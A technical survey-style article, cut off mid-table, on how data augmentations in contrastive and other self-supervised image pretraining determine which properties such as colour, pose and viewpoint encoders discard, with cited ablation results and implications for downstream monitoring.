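# How augmentation choices in self-supervised pretraining decide which distinctions models ignore

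## How a training task tells a model what to ignore

Self-supervised pretraining trains a neural network on data without labels for what a picture shows or what a sentence means. Before anyone has decided what the network will be used for, its designers make up a task whose answers come from the data itself. In masked pretraining, the network predicts hidden parts of an input from the visible parts. In contrastive learning, the network receives altered versions of many inputs, and training makes its representations of versions of the same input more similar and those of different inputs less similar.

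Self-supervised pretraining produces an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called a representation (usually called an embedding when it is used to compare texts or images). Other people then use the encoder for downstream tasks, such as sorting photographs, searching documents or reading scans. Some of its users are overseers, which are people or systems that check inputs, outputs or model behaviour for problems, for instance with a filter for fabricated images or a detector of faulty parts. An overseer that works only from the representation cannot tell apart two inputs that have the same representation.

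Which inputs end up with the same representation depends a good deal on the augmentations, the random changes made to inputs during training, such as a crop, a colour change or a paraphrase. People usually pick these by hand, deciding, for example, that a photograph and a greener copy of it should count as the same thing. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, point out that designers use their knowledge of the domain and try to preserve the meaning of the data, which arguably makes the choice a weak form of supervision even though the data has no labels.

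### One training step

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, set out a recipe for images, SimCLR, that much later work takes over. A step begins with a batch of $N$ images, 4,096 in their default setting. The program alters each image twice at random: it crops out a piece and resizes it, distorts the colours and blurs the result. Each altered version is a view, and the two views of one image form a positive pair. The encoder turns each of the $2N$ views into a representation of 2,048 numbers. A small network on top of the encoder, the projection head, turns each representation into a shorter list $z$ of 128 numbers. The program then compares the lists and computes, for each positive pair $(i, j)$, the loss

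$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The numerator holds the similarity of the two views of one image, and the sum in the denominator runs over every other view in the batch, including the true partner. The fraction can be read as the probability the model gives to the right partner among all the candidates. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is zero when the probability is one and grows as the probability falls. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probability. For example, if a batch has only two images, and similarity is 0.9 between true partners and 0.1 between views of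 different images, then $\tau = 0.5$ gives the right partner a probability of 0.71 and a loss of 0.34. With $\tau = 0.1$, the probability is above 0.999 and the loss is nearly zero.

The program averages the loss over all positive pairs, taken in both orders, and adjusts the weights of the encoder and head slightly to lower it. Then it draws the next batch. After the last step, Chen and colleagues discard the head and keep the encoder. To test the encoder, they freeze its weights and train a linear classifier on its representations. This classifier, called a linear probe, can only weight the numbers in a representation and add them up, so its accuracy indicates what can easily be read from the representation.

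If the only aim were to make two views of the same image alike, the encoder could succeed perfectly by giving the same output for every image. The denominator of the fraction prevents this by penalizing similarity between views of different images. (Some methods don't compare different images and prevent this collapse in other ways.) The encoder therefore benefits from features that match across two views of one image but differ between images.

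The loss comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), which named it InfoNCE. The network in that paper had to pick out, from $N$ samples, the one that really came next in a signal such as speech. The paper also related the loss to mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between the two views in a positive pair is at least $\log N$ minus the loss. The loss therefore cannot fall below $\log N$ minus the mutual information, so information that the two views don't share cannot help to lower it.

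This inequality does not make InfoNCE a reliable measure of mutual information. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of it. They found that a corrected version estimates mutual information well but gives no better representations for downstream tasks. The inequality still holds, and the following example relies only on that.

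### Circles and squares, red and green

Suppose that every image shows a circle or a square, in red or green, and that all four combinations are equally common. Shape and colour then carry one bit each. Suppose the augmentation also repaints each view red or green at random, with equal probability. Two views of one image always have the same shape, but they have the same colour only half the time, as often as two unrelated images do. The views therefore share one bit, the shape, and an encoder gains nothing by also recording colour.

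A weaker augmentation might flip each view's colour with a probability of only 0.1. The two views then agree on colour if neither flips or both do, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Knowing one view's colour leaves about 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the other's, so the views still share about 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits of information about colour.

| Chance that a view flips its colour | Views agree on colour | Information shared about colour |
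|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.05 bits |
| 0.5 (fully random) | 50% | 0 |

When colour augmentation is weak, an encoder can lower its loss by keeping colour. Suppose the model has to choose between the true partner and one stranger. An encoder that keeps only shape is right when the two candidates differ in shape, which happens half the time, and has to guess otherwise. It is therefore right 75% of the time, with an average loss of 0.50 bits. If the augmentation flips the colour of each view with probability 0.1, an encoder that also keeps colour can use it when the shapes match. It is then right 83% of the time, and the loss can fall to 0.42 bits. If the augmentation makes colour fully random, both encoders stay at 75% and 0.50 bits. A description of an encoder's training therefore needs to give the strength of the colour augmentation, not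 only mention that it was used.

These figures are the best that the loss allows, and real training may fall short of them by discarding features that the views still share. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, argue that augmentations seldom scramble one factor and leave the rest unchanged. A hard crop changes a great deal, a blur changes sharpness moderately, and the object's class hardly changes. The researchers made artificial data in which ten underlying factors each varied between views by one of two amounts. An encoder trained with the standard loss discarded the more variable factors entirely, although the views still shared information about them. With a modified loss, which learns a separate weight for each factor, the encoder recovered both kinds.

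### Invariance in the loss, in the head and in the encoder

A representation is invariant to an alteration if it stays the same when the input is altered that way: $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ for encoder $f$, alteration $t$ and every input $x$. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) reserves the word for alterations that are irrelevant to the task. That is sensible when the task is known, but for a pretrained encoder it is disputed which alterations are irrelevant, so the first definition is safer. Invariance also comes in degrees. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025), for example, assumes only that the encoder maps positive pairs to within a small distance of each other.

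A loss can reward invariance to colour without the projection head or the encoder learning it. Arithmetic like that above shows only that the loss rewards the invariance, provided the augmentation scrambles colour enough. Whether the projection head learns it depends on how the training went. Downstream users care about whether the encoder learns it, which needs separate evidence because the loss applies to the head's output and reaches the encoder only through the head.

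Chen and colleagues already suspected that the head discards information about colour or orientation that the layer before it keeps. Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, builds a mathematical theory on that idea, using the example of a classifier that has to tell cat breeds apart by coat colour. If the loss applied directly to the encoder, training with colour changes would push the encoder to discard coat colour. With a head, much of that discarding can happen in the head instead. On small photographs, Chaudhry found that the squared spread of rotated copies of an image was about 22 times smaller after the head than before it. But distances between different classes also shrank, and relative to those distances the rotated copies were only about 1.2 times closer together.

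*Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) reports a similar effect on coloured digits, where adding a head left more information about colour in the encoder's output. The paper suggests that the head takes on the invariance, which is then lost when the head is removed, but cautions that this may not carry over to real images.

How much the head keeps the encoder from becoming invariant varies a lot. Rusak and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect which alterations an image had undergone, a task on which guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy averaged 57.7% from the encoder and 51.8% from the head. On the much larger ImageNet, the figures were 74.4% and 53.0%. By this linear test, both heads were close to invariant. The CIFAR-10 encoder was fairly close too, but the ImageNet encoder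 clearly kept a good deal of information about the alterations, a difference that can't be seen in the loss.

### A theorem about content and style

Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a contrastive objective keeps exactly what the augmentations leave unchanged. They assume that a fixed process renders each image from a list of underlying factors, which they divide into content, which no augmentation changes, and style, which augmentations may change. Even background colour counts as content if the augmentations never change it.

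- The rendering process is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, so that the image determines its factors.
- The factors are continuous, with a smooth probability density that is positive almost everywhere. They need not be independent, and content may influence style.
- The content factors are identical in the original and in the augmented view.
- Each augmentation changes a random subset of the style factors. Every style factor has some chance of belonging to that subset, and the new values follow a smooth density that covers at least a small neighbourhood of the old ones.

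Take, then, any smooth encoder $g$ that has exactly as many outputs as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1, and that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the augmented version of $x$. The first term is the average squared distance within a positive pair. The second, the entropy $H$, measures how widely the outputs spread. The theorem is that such an encoder holds all the information about content and nothing else, up to an invertible re-coding.

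In the proof, an encoder that depends only on content makes the first term zero and can still spread its outputs evenly, which gives the second term its best possible value. Any other encoder that does equally well must also make the first term zero, which it could not do if its output changed with style. The link to InfoNCE holds only in the limit. The numerator of InfoNCE pulls positive pairs together and its denominator spreads all outputs apart, and the loss comes to resemble the expression above as the number of negatives grows without bound.

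Practice departs from this in several ways, most of which von Kügelgen and colleagues list. Nobody knows the number of content factors in a set of photographs. When they gave the encoder more outputs than there were content factors, it filled the spare ones with style, since that raises the entropy. When they gave it too few, it kept only a mixture of the content. Many real factors, such as the class of an object, are discrete. Batches are finite, and training may stop well short of the minimum. Altering the pixels also tends to cause correlated changes in several factors, which can break the assumption about how style varies.

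The paper also reports an experiment with rendered 3D objects. Neither cropping nor changing colours alters an object's class, so class should be part of the content the encoder keeps under either augmentation. However, with colour distortion alone, a linear classifier identified the class with only 42% accuracy. With small crops alone, accuracy was 14%, the rate expected from guessing among seven classes. With both augmentations, it was 100%. The paper's explanation for the failures is that the encoder relied on shortcuts.

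A representation that keeps content and "nothing else" can still predict style if style depends on content. In simulations where all the factors were independent, the representation predicted hardly any of the variation in style ($R^2$ of 0.06 to 0.07, where 1 is perfect). When factors depended on each other within the content block and within the style block, but not across the two, $R^2$ was 0.37. When style also depended causally on content, it was 0.80. The theorem allows this last increase, because whatever content predicts about style remains predictable. A user may therefore still be able to guess a discarded feature fairly well if it correlates with one the encoder kept. The guess will fail in the unusual cases where the two features don't occur together, which may well be the cases an overseer is looking for.

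The set-up defines content as whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, so whoever chooses the augmentations decides what counts as content and what counts as style. This doesn't depend on the proof, so it holds despite these gaps. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise keeping it in mind in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging.

### Sharing only what the task needs

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, propose that the two views should share as little information as possible while each keeps everything the original image holds about the task label $y$. If the views share too little, the encoder misses information the task needs. With too much shared information, it also encodes noise that can make the downstream classifier generalise worse.

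As expected, when the two views were patches cut from the same photograph at growing distances, accuracy on later tasks rose, peaked at an offset of 128 pixels and then fell. Another experiment placed moving digits on photographic backgrounds and controlled what the views had in common. When the views shared only the digit, a linear probe misclassified the digit 16.8% of the time and the background 88.6% of the time. When they shared only the background, the error was 88.6% on digits and 51.7% on backgrounds. Digits and backgrounds each had ten classes, so guessing would give an error of about 90%.

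The principle assumes a known task. In the example of circles and squares, fully random colour is ideal for someone sorting by shape, but it removes the information needed to sort by colour. Someone who needs both needs views that share both, which leaves each of the other two with a bit of information they can't use. Tian and colleagues trained a network to generate views without any labels. It tended to remove too much information, and results varied between runs, which they attributed to the lack of information about the task. Adding labels for 5,000 images largely fixed this, and accuracy on ordinary RGB images rose from 82.4% to 86.0%. Someone who begins overseeing a model years after pretraining can't supply labels at that stage.

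Theorists usually assume that augmentations change only features that later tasks don't need. In *An Analysis of Self-Supervised Pre-Training with Dependent Samples*, for example, Fleissner, Ghoshdastidar and Kpotufe (2026) treat the directions in which augmentations move a representation as irrelevant to those tasks. They caution that too many augmentations may also remove the features that matter, as would happen if the masks together covered every pixel.

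This insensitivity is sometimes useful. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge*, Liu, Petersen and colleagues (2026) convert MRI scans into CT scans, which show the same anatomy with very different brightness and contrast. They use encoders of the DINO family because training has made these roughly insensitive to colour and contrast. A tool for detecting unusual contrast would need an encoder that is sensitive to it. Tian and colleagues note that a choice of colour space "may hide or reveal different properties of the data", and they compare choosing views to choosing training data and annotations.

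### What later processing cannot restore

A better classifier cannot recover information that a representation has lost if it works from that representation alone. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. If $Y$ is some property of the input, $Z$ the representation and $W$ anything computed from $Z$ alone, then $W$ holds at most as much information about $Y$ as $Z$ does: $I(Y;W) \leq I(Y;Z)$. Van den Oord and colleagues use an instance of this when they note that two encoded signals cannot share more information than the signals themselves. *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020), a review, gives another instance, in which the representations of two views cannot share more information than a representation holds about its own input.

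If an encoder for the coloured shapes outputs only "circle" or "square", a monitor built on its output will get the colour right half the time. Making the monitor larger or training it on a million labelled examples won't help.

The inequality applies only when the encoder's output is used alone, however. An overseer who can also look at the original image, or at a second encoder's output, is not limited by what the first encoder lost. Retraining the encoder can also recover lost information, because the retrained network computes from the input again. The inequality also limits only the steps that come after the loss. The head comes after the encoder, so the encoder's output may still contain information that the head has destroyed.

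A weak probe's failure to detect a distinction doesn't establish that the model has lost it. Van den Oord and colleagues tested how well classifiers could distinguish 41 speech sounds using their speech model's representations. A linear probe reached 64.6% accuracy. Adding a single hidden layer to the classifier raised accuracy on the same representations to 72.5%, so they contained some of the information that the linear probe had missed.

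## Colour changes in SimCLR and its successors

Two crops of one photograph usually share most of their colours. Two pieces of a forest scene, for example, are both largely green. A network can therefore match crops by comparing their overall colour, without learning the shape of anything in the picture. Chen and colleagues suspected that cropping alone encourages this shortcut. They plotted histograms of pixel intensity for several crops of two photographs, and the histograms alone were enough to tell the photographs apart. Their method therefore includes colour distortion, which combines colour jitter (random shifts in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue) with occasional conversion to greyscale.

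The histograms show only that the shortcut is available. The evidence that networks use it is indirect and comes from ablations, experiments that change one part of the training method and retrain the network.

### Single alterations, pairs and strengths

Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR with single alterations and with pairs of them. The alterations included cropping, colour distortion, rotation, blanking out a patch, blur and an edge filter. ImageNet photographs differ in size, so every image needs cropping, which makes it hard to study other alterations on their own. The researchers therefore cropped all images and applied the alteration under test to only one of the two views. This lowered accuracy, but they expected it to leave the comparison between alterations much the same.

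When SimCLR's network was trained with a single augmentation, it could match two views of the same image almost perfectly but still learned poor representations, as measured by a linear probe. Combining two augmentations made the matching task harder and the representations much better. Random cropping with colour distortion stood out among the combinations.

They then varied the strength of the colour distortion and trained an ordinary supervised network on the same altered images for comparison. Both columns show accuracy on ImageNet.

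| Colour distortion | SimCLR, linear probe | Supervised network |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 1/8 | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| Strength 1/4 | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| Strength 1/2 | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| Strength 1 | 63.2% | 75.7% |
| Strength 1, with blur | 64.5% | 75.4% |

Stronger distortion did not improve the supervised network. Its accuracy fell, though the decline may be a little exaggerated, since longer training recovered about half a point at the stronger settings. The lack of improvement fits the shortcut explanation. A network can pair up crops by matching overall colour, but it can't name the object in a photograph that way, so training with labels already pushes a supervised network towards shape. AutoAugment, a set of alterations that other researchers had tuned for supervised learning, gave the supervised network its best result, 77.1%, but brought SimCLR only to 61.1%.

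### Who pays for the gain

Average accuracy over ImageNet's 1,000 categories can rise while accuracy on some categories falls. In *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning*, Zhang and Ma (2022) measured the proportion of ImageNet categories that each of five augmentations helps, which ranges from 41% to 92%. They report that colour jitter helps most categories but harms flowers, while rotation does the opposite. Their example is the morning glory, whose colour helps identify it.

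The harm grows with the strength of the jitter. In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained encoders on STL10, a set of small photographs, varying only the strength of the jitter. They used SimSiam, a method that makes two views of an image predict each other without comparing different images. As jitter grew stronger, the encoders' representations shared less information with the images' colour histograms, and linear classifiers became worse at recognising flowers and dishes of food. The information estimate relies on InfoNCE, so its trend is more informative than its exact values, but this limitation doesn't apply to the accuracy results.

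The two parts of colour distortion may not matter equally. In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) used different colour changes to train SimSiam encoders on CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in 100 classes. They then fitted linear classifiers for those classes and for 102 kinds of flower.

| Colour changes in pretraining | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.93% | 36.47% |
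| Jitter without greyscale | 41.96% | 36.96% |
| Jitter with greyscale (the default) | 59.93% | 30.00% |
| Planckian jitter | 47.31% | 42.75% |

Jitter without greyscale made almost no difference. Adding greyscale raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 18 points and lowered it on flowers by 7. A plausible reason is that jitter shifts hue by a limited amount, whereas a grey view has no hue to match. *Augmentation-aware Self-supervised Learning with Conditioned Projector* (Przewięźlikowski, Pyla and colleagues, 2023) uses a recipe that turns each view grey with a probability of 0.2, so at least one view is grey in 36% of positive pairs. I would not rely on single figures from this ablation, though.

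 Jittering only hue and saturation gave 32.46% on CIFAR-100, well below no colour change at all, which is hard to explain.

Planckian jitter, which the paper proposes, recolours a photograph as if it had been taken under different light, ranging from a warm 3,000 kelvin to a bluish 15,000. The encoder learns to tolerate changes in lighting but still benefits from recording the colours of objects. Encoders trained with the default augmentations had far fewer neurons that respond more strongly to colour images than to grey ones.

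With larger, 224-pixel images and pretraining on ImageNet, the default recipe no longer did worse on flowers, reaching 93.16% accuracy against 90.29% for Planckian jitter. Zini and colleagues suggest that shape and texture identify a flower well enough at that resolution. On a texture dataset, however, Planckian jitter still led by 77.42% to 71.44%. Joining the representations of both encoders raised accuracy to 80.49%, whereas joining those of two default encoders gave only 73.47%, so the longer representation explains little of the gain. The effect of losing colour information therefore depends on what other clues the task offers.

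Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, visualised the higher-layer features of supervised and contrastive networks trained on CIFAR-10. Both networks had features for object shapes, but the supervised network had many more colour features. Only the contrastive network had trained with colour distortion, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the augmentation. The paper better isolates the augmentation by comparing contrastive networks trained with and without colour distortion. The network trained with crops alone kept a dense mixture of colour features. Adding colour distortion removed part of this mixture and sharpened the features for edges and shapes.

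Wen and Li's theory explains how augmentation affects which features a network learns. They model an input as a sparse signal, which is the part worth learning, plus dense noise. The augmentation randomly splits the input's coordinates into two halves, one for each view. Because the signal spreads over many coordinates, the two views share it, but they don't share the noise. Wen and Li prove that a simple network trained this way learns the signal, and that without augmentation it learns the noise. They call the unwanted features "spurious", which suits colour when the task is to recognise cars, but colour is useful for recognising flowers, and the same process removes it.

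Some users of SimCLR have left colour distortion out. In *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification*, Johnson, Hari and colleagues (2021) adapted SimCLR to 5,824 images of the night sky. Colour distortion improved classification somewhat but made the representations worse for clustering and other tasks, so they kept only crops and flips. They give no figures for this comparison, and since colour distortion also changes brightness and contrast, the damage may not have involved hue. They used clustering to look for types of aurora that the six existing labels didn't distinguish, and it favoured twelve groups. Classification accuracy on the six labels would not have revealed the damage.

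### Predicting how two views differ

Dropping colour distortion gives up its benefits for shape. Lee and colleagues keep it and add a second training task, AugSelf, that an encoder can solve only if it also records colour. (An earlier remedy, leave-one-out contrastive learning, needs extra views for each augmentation.) A training step goes as follows:

1. The program draws two random augmentations for an image and records their settings. Colour jitter has four, for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Cropping also has four, for position and size.
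2. The encoder turns both views into representations, and the usual loss acts on them through the projection head.
3. A separate small network takes the two representations straight from the encoder and predicts the difference between the settings. If the brightness setting was 0.8 for one view and 0.3 for the other, the right answer is 0.5.
4. The program adds the squared error of this prediction to the usual loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

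$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{SimSiam}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{AugSelf}}$$

After training, users need only the encoder. The first term still rewards invariance to colour, but the head can supply much of that invariance. The second term bypasses the head, so an encoder that discards colour makes more prediction errors, which raise the loss.

With an encoder pretrained on STL10, predicting both the crop and colour-jitter settings raised accuracy on flowers from 59.19% to 72.18% and on food from 33.99% to 41.58%. Most of the gain on flowers came from predicting the jitter settings, which alone gave 71.08%. Predicting only the crop settings gave 62.05%. Accuracy on STL10's own classes didn't fall (85.19% before, 85.70% after). With a larger encoder pretrained on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy on flowers improved less, from 88.06% to 90.70%.

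A more direct test used linear classifiers to identify which of six orders an image's red, green and blue channels were in. Guessing gives about 17% accuracy. The ordinary SimSiam encoder reached 24.66%, although people can easily see when red and blue are swapped. With AugSelf, accuracy was 60.49%. Neither encoder's pretraining included images with swapped channels.

The gains extend to classifying plant diseases, a task closer to inspection, in which leaf colour matters. With one labelled example for each of five disease classes, accuracy rose from 65.73% to 71.80% for encoders trained with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that compares each image with a stored queue of others.

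### Giving the projection head the settings

Przewięźlikowski and colleagues keep the usual loss, which compares the outputs of the projection head, but change the head's input. Their method, CASSLE, uses 14 numbers to describe how each view was altered. Eleven are settings for cropping, jitter, blur, flipping and greyscale. The other three measure how much the jitter shifted the image's average red, green and blue. A small network turns the 14 numbers into 64, which CASSLE appends to the encoder's representation before passing it to the head.

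Suppose colour jitter makes one view of a yellow flower look orange. A projection head that receives only the representation can best match the two views by ignoring colour. If the head also receives the size of the colour shift, it can correct for the shift and use the flower's yellow to match the views. This works only if the representation contains the colour, so the ordinary loss now rewards the encoder for keeping it.

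To check that the head uses the settings, the researchers took 5,000 positive pairs and replaced the settings of one view with random ones. The true settings gave a better match in 92% of cases. Zhang and Ma had already used a similar idea, appending a description of the jitter to the representation before it entered the head. They also applied separate losses at four depths of the encoder, so that less important augmentations affected only the deepest layers.

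The table below compares the two remedies by their accuracy on flowers. Barlow Twins is another method that does not compare different images. MoCo-v3 is a later version of MoCo, used here with a small transformer as the encoder.

| Base method and pretraining data | Unchanged | Predicting differences | Conditioned head |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam, STL10 | 59.19% | 72.18% | – |
| SimSiam, ImageNet-100 | 88.06% | 90.70% | – |
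| MoCo-v2, ImageNet-100 | 82.43% | 85.70% | 86.51% |
| Barlow Twins, ImageNet-100 | 87.13% | 86.68% | 87.99% |
| MoCo-v3, ImageNet | 81.48% | 83.13% | 82.42% |

Neither remedy is better in every case, and with Barlow Twins both effects are under one point. For MoCo-v2, much of the conditioned head's advantage seems to come from the three measured colour shifts. Accuracy on flowers rose from 84.50% with all the other settings to 86.55% when these shifts were added.

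The two remedies differ in how strongly they push the encoder to keep colour. AugSelf explicitly penalises the loss of colour information, and a designer can strengthen the penalty by raising $\lambda$. With the conditioned head, the encoder keeps colour only as far as this helps with matching. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues consider it an advantage that this method has no weight to balance, but someone who needs to preserve a particular distinction may prefer the penalty. Both methods require someone to identify the distinction before pretraining and describe the alteration in numbers, so they can't help an overseer who receives a finished encoder.

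### Colour in current encoders

Recent measurements suggest that widely used encoders are quite sensitive to colour. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) tested eleven encoders on 330 standard colours. They compared the distances between the encoders' representations of them with those in a model of human colour categories, based on a survey of 2,496 people. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rank all the distances in the same order. Two masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images, scored highest, at 0.67. DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder that researchers have since also trained without colour jitter, scored 0.55 to 0.58 depending on its size. It did no worse than encoders trained with class labels or captions, which scored 0.44 to 0.56. The masked autoencoders may have scored highest because reconstructing pixels requires colour, but the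 encoders also differ in data, size and other details, and Igali and Shamoi claim only an association.

Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, tested about 50 encoders on much finer differences. They sampled 500 colours around each of 18 reference colours, half of them too close to the reference for people to distinguish. They then measured the overlap between that half and the 250 colours each encoder placed nearest to the reference. The best overlap was about 0.22, where 1 is perfect, and self-supervised encoders generally did better than supervised ones. They warn against relying on frozen embeddings for colour matching or fine product inspection. The warning is sensible, but the scores are puzzling because picking 250 of the 500 colours at random would give a higher overlap, about 0.33, so the ranking needs some caution.

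An encoder's features can also preserve colour in a form that is easy to manipulate. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) swaps red and blue in reconstructed pictures by applying a linear map to the features of SigLIP 2, an encoder trained partly on captions.

A probe's success at naming an object's colour may depend partly on the object's identity. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained linear probes to name an object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana, and tested them on kinds of object not used in training. On colour photographs, probes on DINOv2's best layer scored 71.1% for the smallest version and 80.6% for the largest. On greyscale photographs, they still scored 46.2% to 51.8%, compared with 14% for always naming the most common colour. Chen et al. also converted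 pictures of unusually coloured objects to greyscale. Across five encoders, probes still recovered the objects' typical colours well above the baseline, but not the unusual colours.

Someone checking whether an encoder has kept colour should therefore test it on objects in unexpected colours. None of these studies specifically examines skin tone, traffic lights or warning colours. Results for flowers and bananas may not apply to these cases, because people and traffic lights come in several colours and recognising the object does little to show which colour is present.

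## Crops, flips and rotations: position, pose and which way is up

Unlike colour distortion, crops, flips and rotations change where things are in a photograph, how much of them is visible and which way they face. An encoder that ignores these changes may be good at naming objects but poor at estimating a person's pose, detecting that a part is upside down or telling the left side of a body from the right.

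### What matching crops teaches an encoder

Most contrastive recipes for images use random crops that cover between 20% and 100% of a photograph. One crop of a dog might show its head and another its hind legs, and the loss trains the encoder to represent them alike. These recipes also need colour distortion, because two crops usually share colours that the encoder could use to match them.

Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) argue in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that cropping teaches an encoder to tolerate occlusion, where something hides part of an object. A crop that cuts off half of a dog has much the same effect as a fence that hides half of it. But no crop of a photograph taken from the front shows the dog from behind, so cropping gives an encoder little reason to represent different viewpoints alike.

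They tested this with a score based on single numbers in the representation. For each number, they set a threshold so that about as many images exceed it as one class contains. Then they checked how reliably the number exceeds its threshold on images of a given class while one condition, such as the camera angle, varies. The score, out of 100, averages the ten most reliable numbers for each class. PIRL, in the last column, is a contrastive method that cuts its crops into smaller pieces.

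| What varies | Trained with labels | MoCo-v2 | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 80.89 | 84.19 | 84.46 |
| Viewpoint | 89.54 | 85.15 | 85.80 |
| Direction of the light | 94.63 | 90.28 | 87.70 |
| Colour of the light | 99.88 | 99.66 | 99.68 |
| Different objects of one kind | 66.11 | 62.49 | 52.97 |

The contrastive encoders beat the supervised one only on occlusion. They score low in the last row because the training task pushes apart the representations of two different chairs just as it does those of a chair and a dog.

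Matching crops also makes sense only if both crops show the same object. In a photograph of a living area, one crop might contain a couch and another a refrigerator, and the loss then rewards the encoder for representing the two alike. ImageNet largely avoids this problem because its photographs tend to show one object near the centre. To find out how much this matters, Purushwalkam and Gupta trained MoCo-v2 on three sets of about 118,000 images: everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, single objects cut out of those scenes, and a random tenth of ImageNet. They then tested how well a linear classifier recognised objects in another dataset, both in whole photographs and in cut-outs of single objects, measured by mean average precision, where 100 is perfect.

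| Pretraining images | Whole photographs | Single objects |
|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.39 | 71.94 |
| Objects cut out of COCO | 59.60 | 75.29 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.32 | 73.85 |

The encoder trained on scenes did best on whole photographs, where a television is a clue that there is also a couch, and worst on single objects. Its poor result on single objects may have been due only to the mismatch between training on scenes and testing on cut-outs. To check, the researchers used whole photographs that contained either a table or a chair but not both. The encoder trained on cut-outs still did better, but only slightly (74.92 to 73.64), so the mismatch may well explain part of the result.

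Video can supply positive pairs that crops can't, because objects in it turn, bend and pass behind each other. Purushwalkam and Gupta tracked regions through video and paired views at least 40 frames apart. Compared with ordinary MoCo-v2 training on frames from the same videos, this raised the viewpoint score from 81.55 to 84.97 and precision on single objects from 70.91 to 75.86. MoCo-v2 trained on ten times as many ImageNet photographs had only a slightly higher viewpoint score. Greater tolerance of viewpoint might make an object's pose harder to read from the representation, but Purushwalkam and Gupta didn't test this.

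### Separating spatial changes from changes in appearance

In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) isolated the effect of augmentation by training three MoCo-v2 encoders on ImageNet that differed only in their augmentations. The default encoder used crops, horizontal flips, colour jitter, greyscale and blur. The spatial encoder used only the crops and flips, and the appearance encoder used only the jitter, greyscale and blur. They then altered 1,000 new images and measured the cosine similarity between each image's representations before and after. A similarity of 1 means the alteration made no difference.

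| Encoder | Rotation | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Spatial | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Appearance | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Trained with labels | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Untrained | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

None of the three recipes includes rotation, yet the spatial encoder is far less sensitive to it than the appearance encoder, which barely differs from an untrained network in this respect. Invariance to crops and flips evidently extends to other spatial changes. Users therefore can't identify every change that training has made an encoder less sensitive to from its list of augmentations alone.

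The invariances also carried over to real changes. For photographs of the same object from different angles, similarity was 0.88 with the spatial encoder, 0.77 with the default and 0.64 with the appearance encoder. When the colour of the light on samples of material changed, the order reversed, with 0.78 for the spatial encoder, 0.97 for the default and 0.99 for the appearance encoder. The spatial encoder was the most stable when a spotlight moved around an object (0.90, against 0.79 for the appearance encoder), although lighting seems to be a matter of appearance. Ericsson and Gouk point out that a moving spotlight leaves different parts of the object in the dark, which resembles occlusion.

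An encoder that is less sensitive to a property can still retain information about it. On rendered 3D objects, the researchers predicted an object's rotation from the spatial encoder's representation with an $R^2$ of 0.62 to 0.67, depending on the axis, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 from the appearance encoder. For the object's colour, the $R^2$ was 0.93 from the spatial encoder and 0.56 from the appearance encoder. They used a flexible, nonlinear regression with about 20,000 training examples, so a linear probe might have predicted these properties less accurately.

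They also compared the encoders on ordinary tasks. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and $R^2$ for the others, which involve locating facial points (in 300W and CelebA) and body joints.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | Flowers | Faces (300W) | Faces (CelebA) | Body pose |
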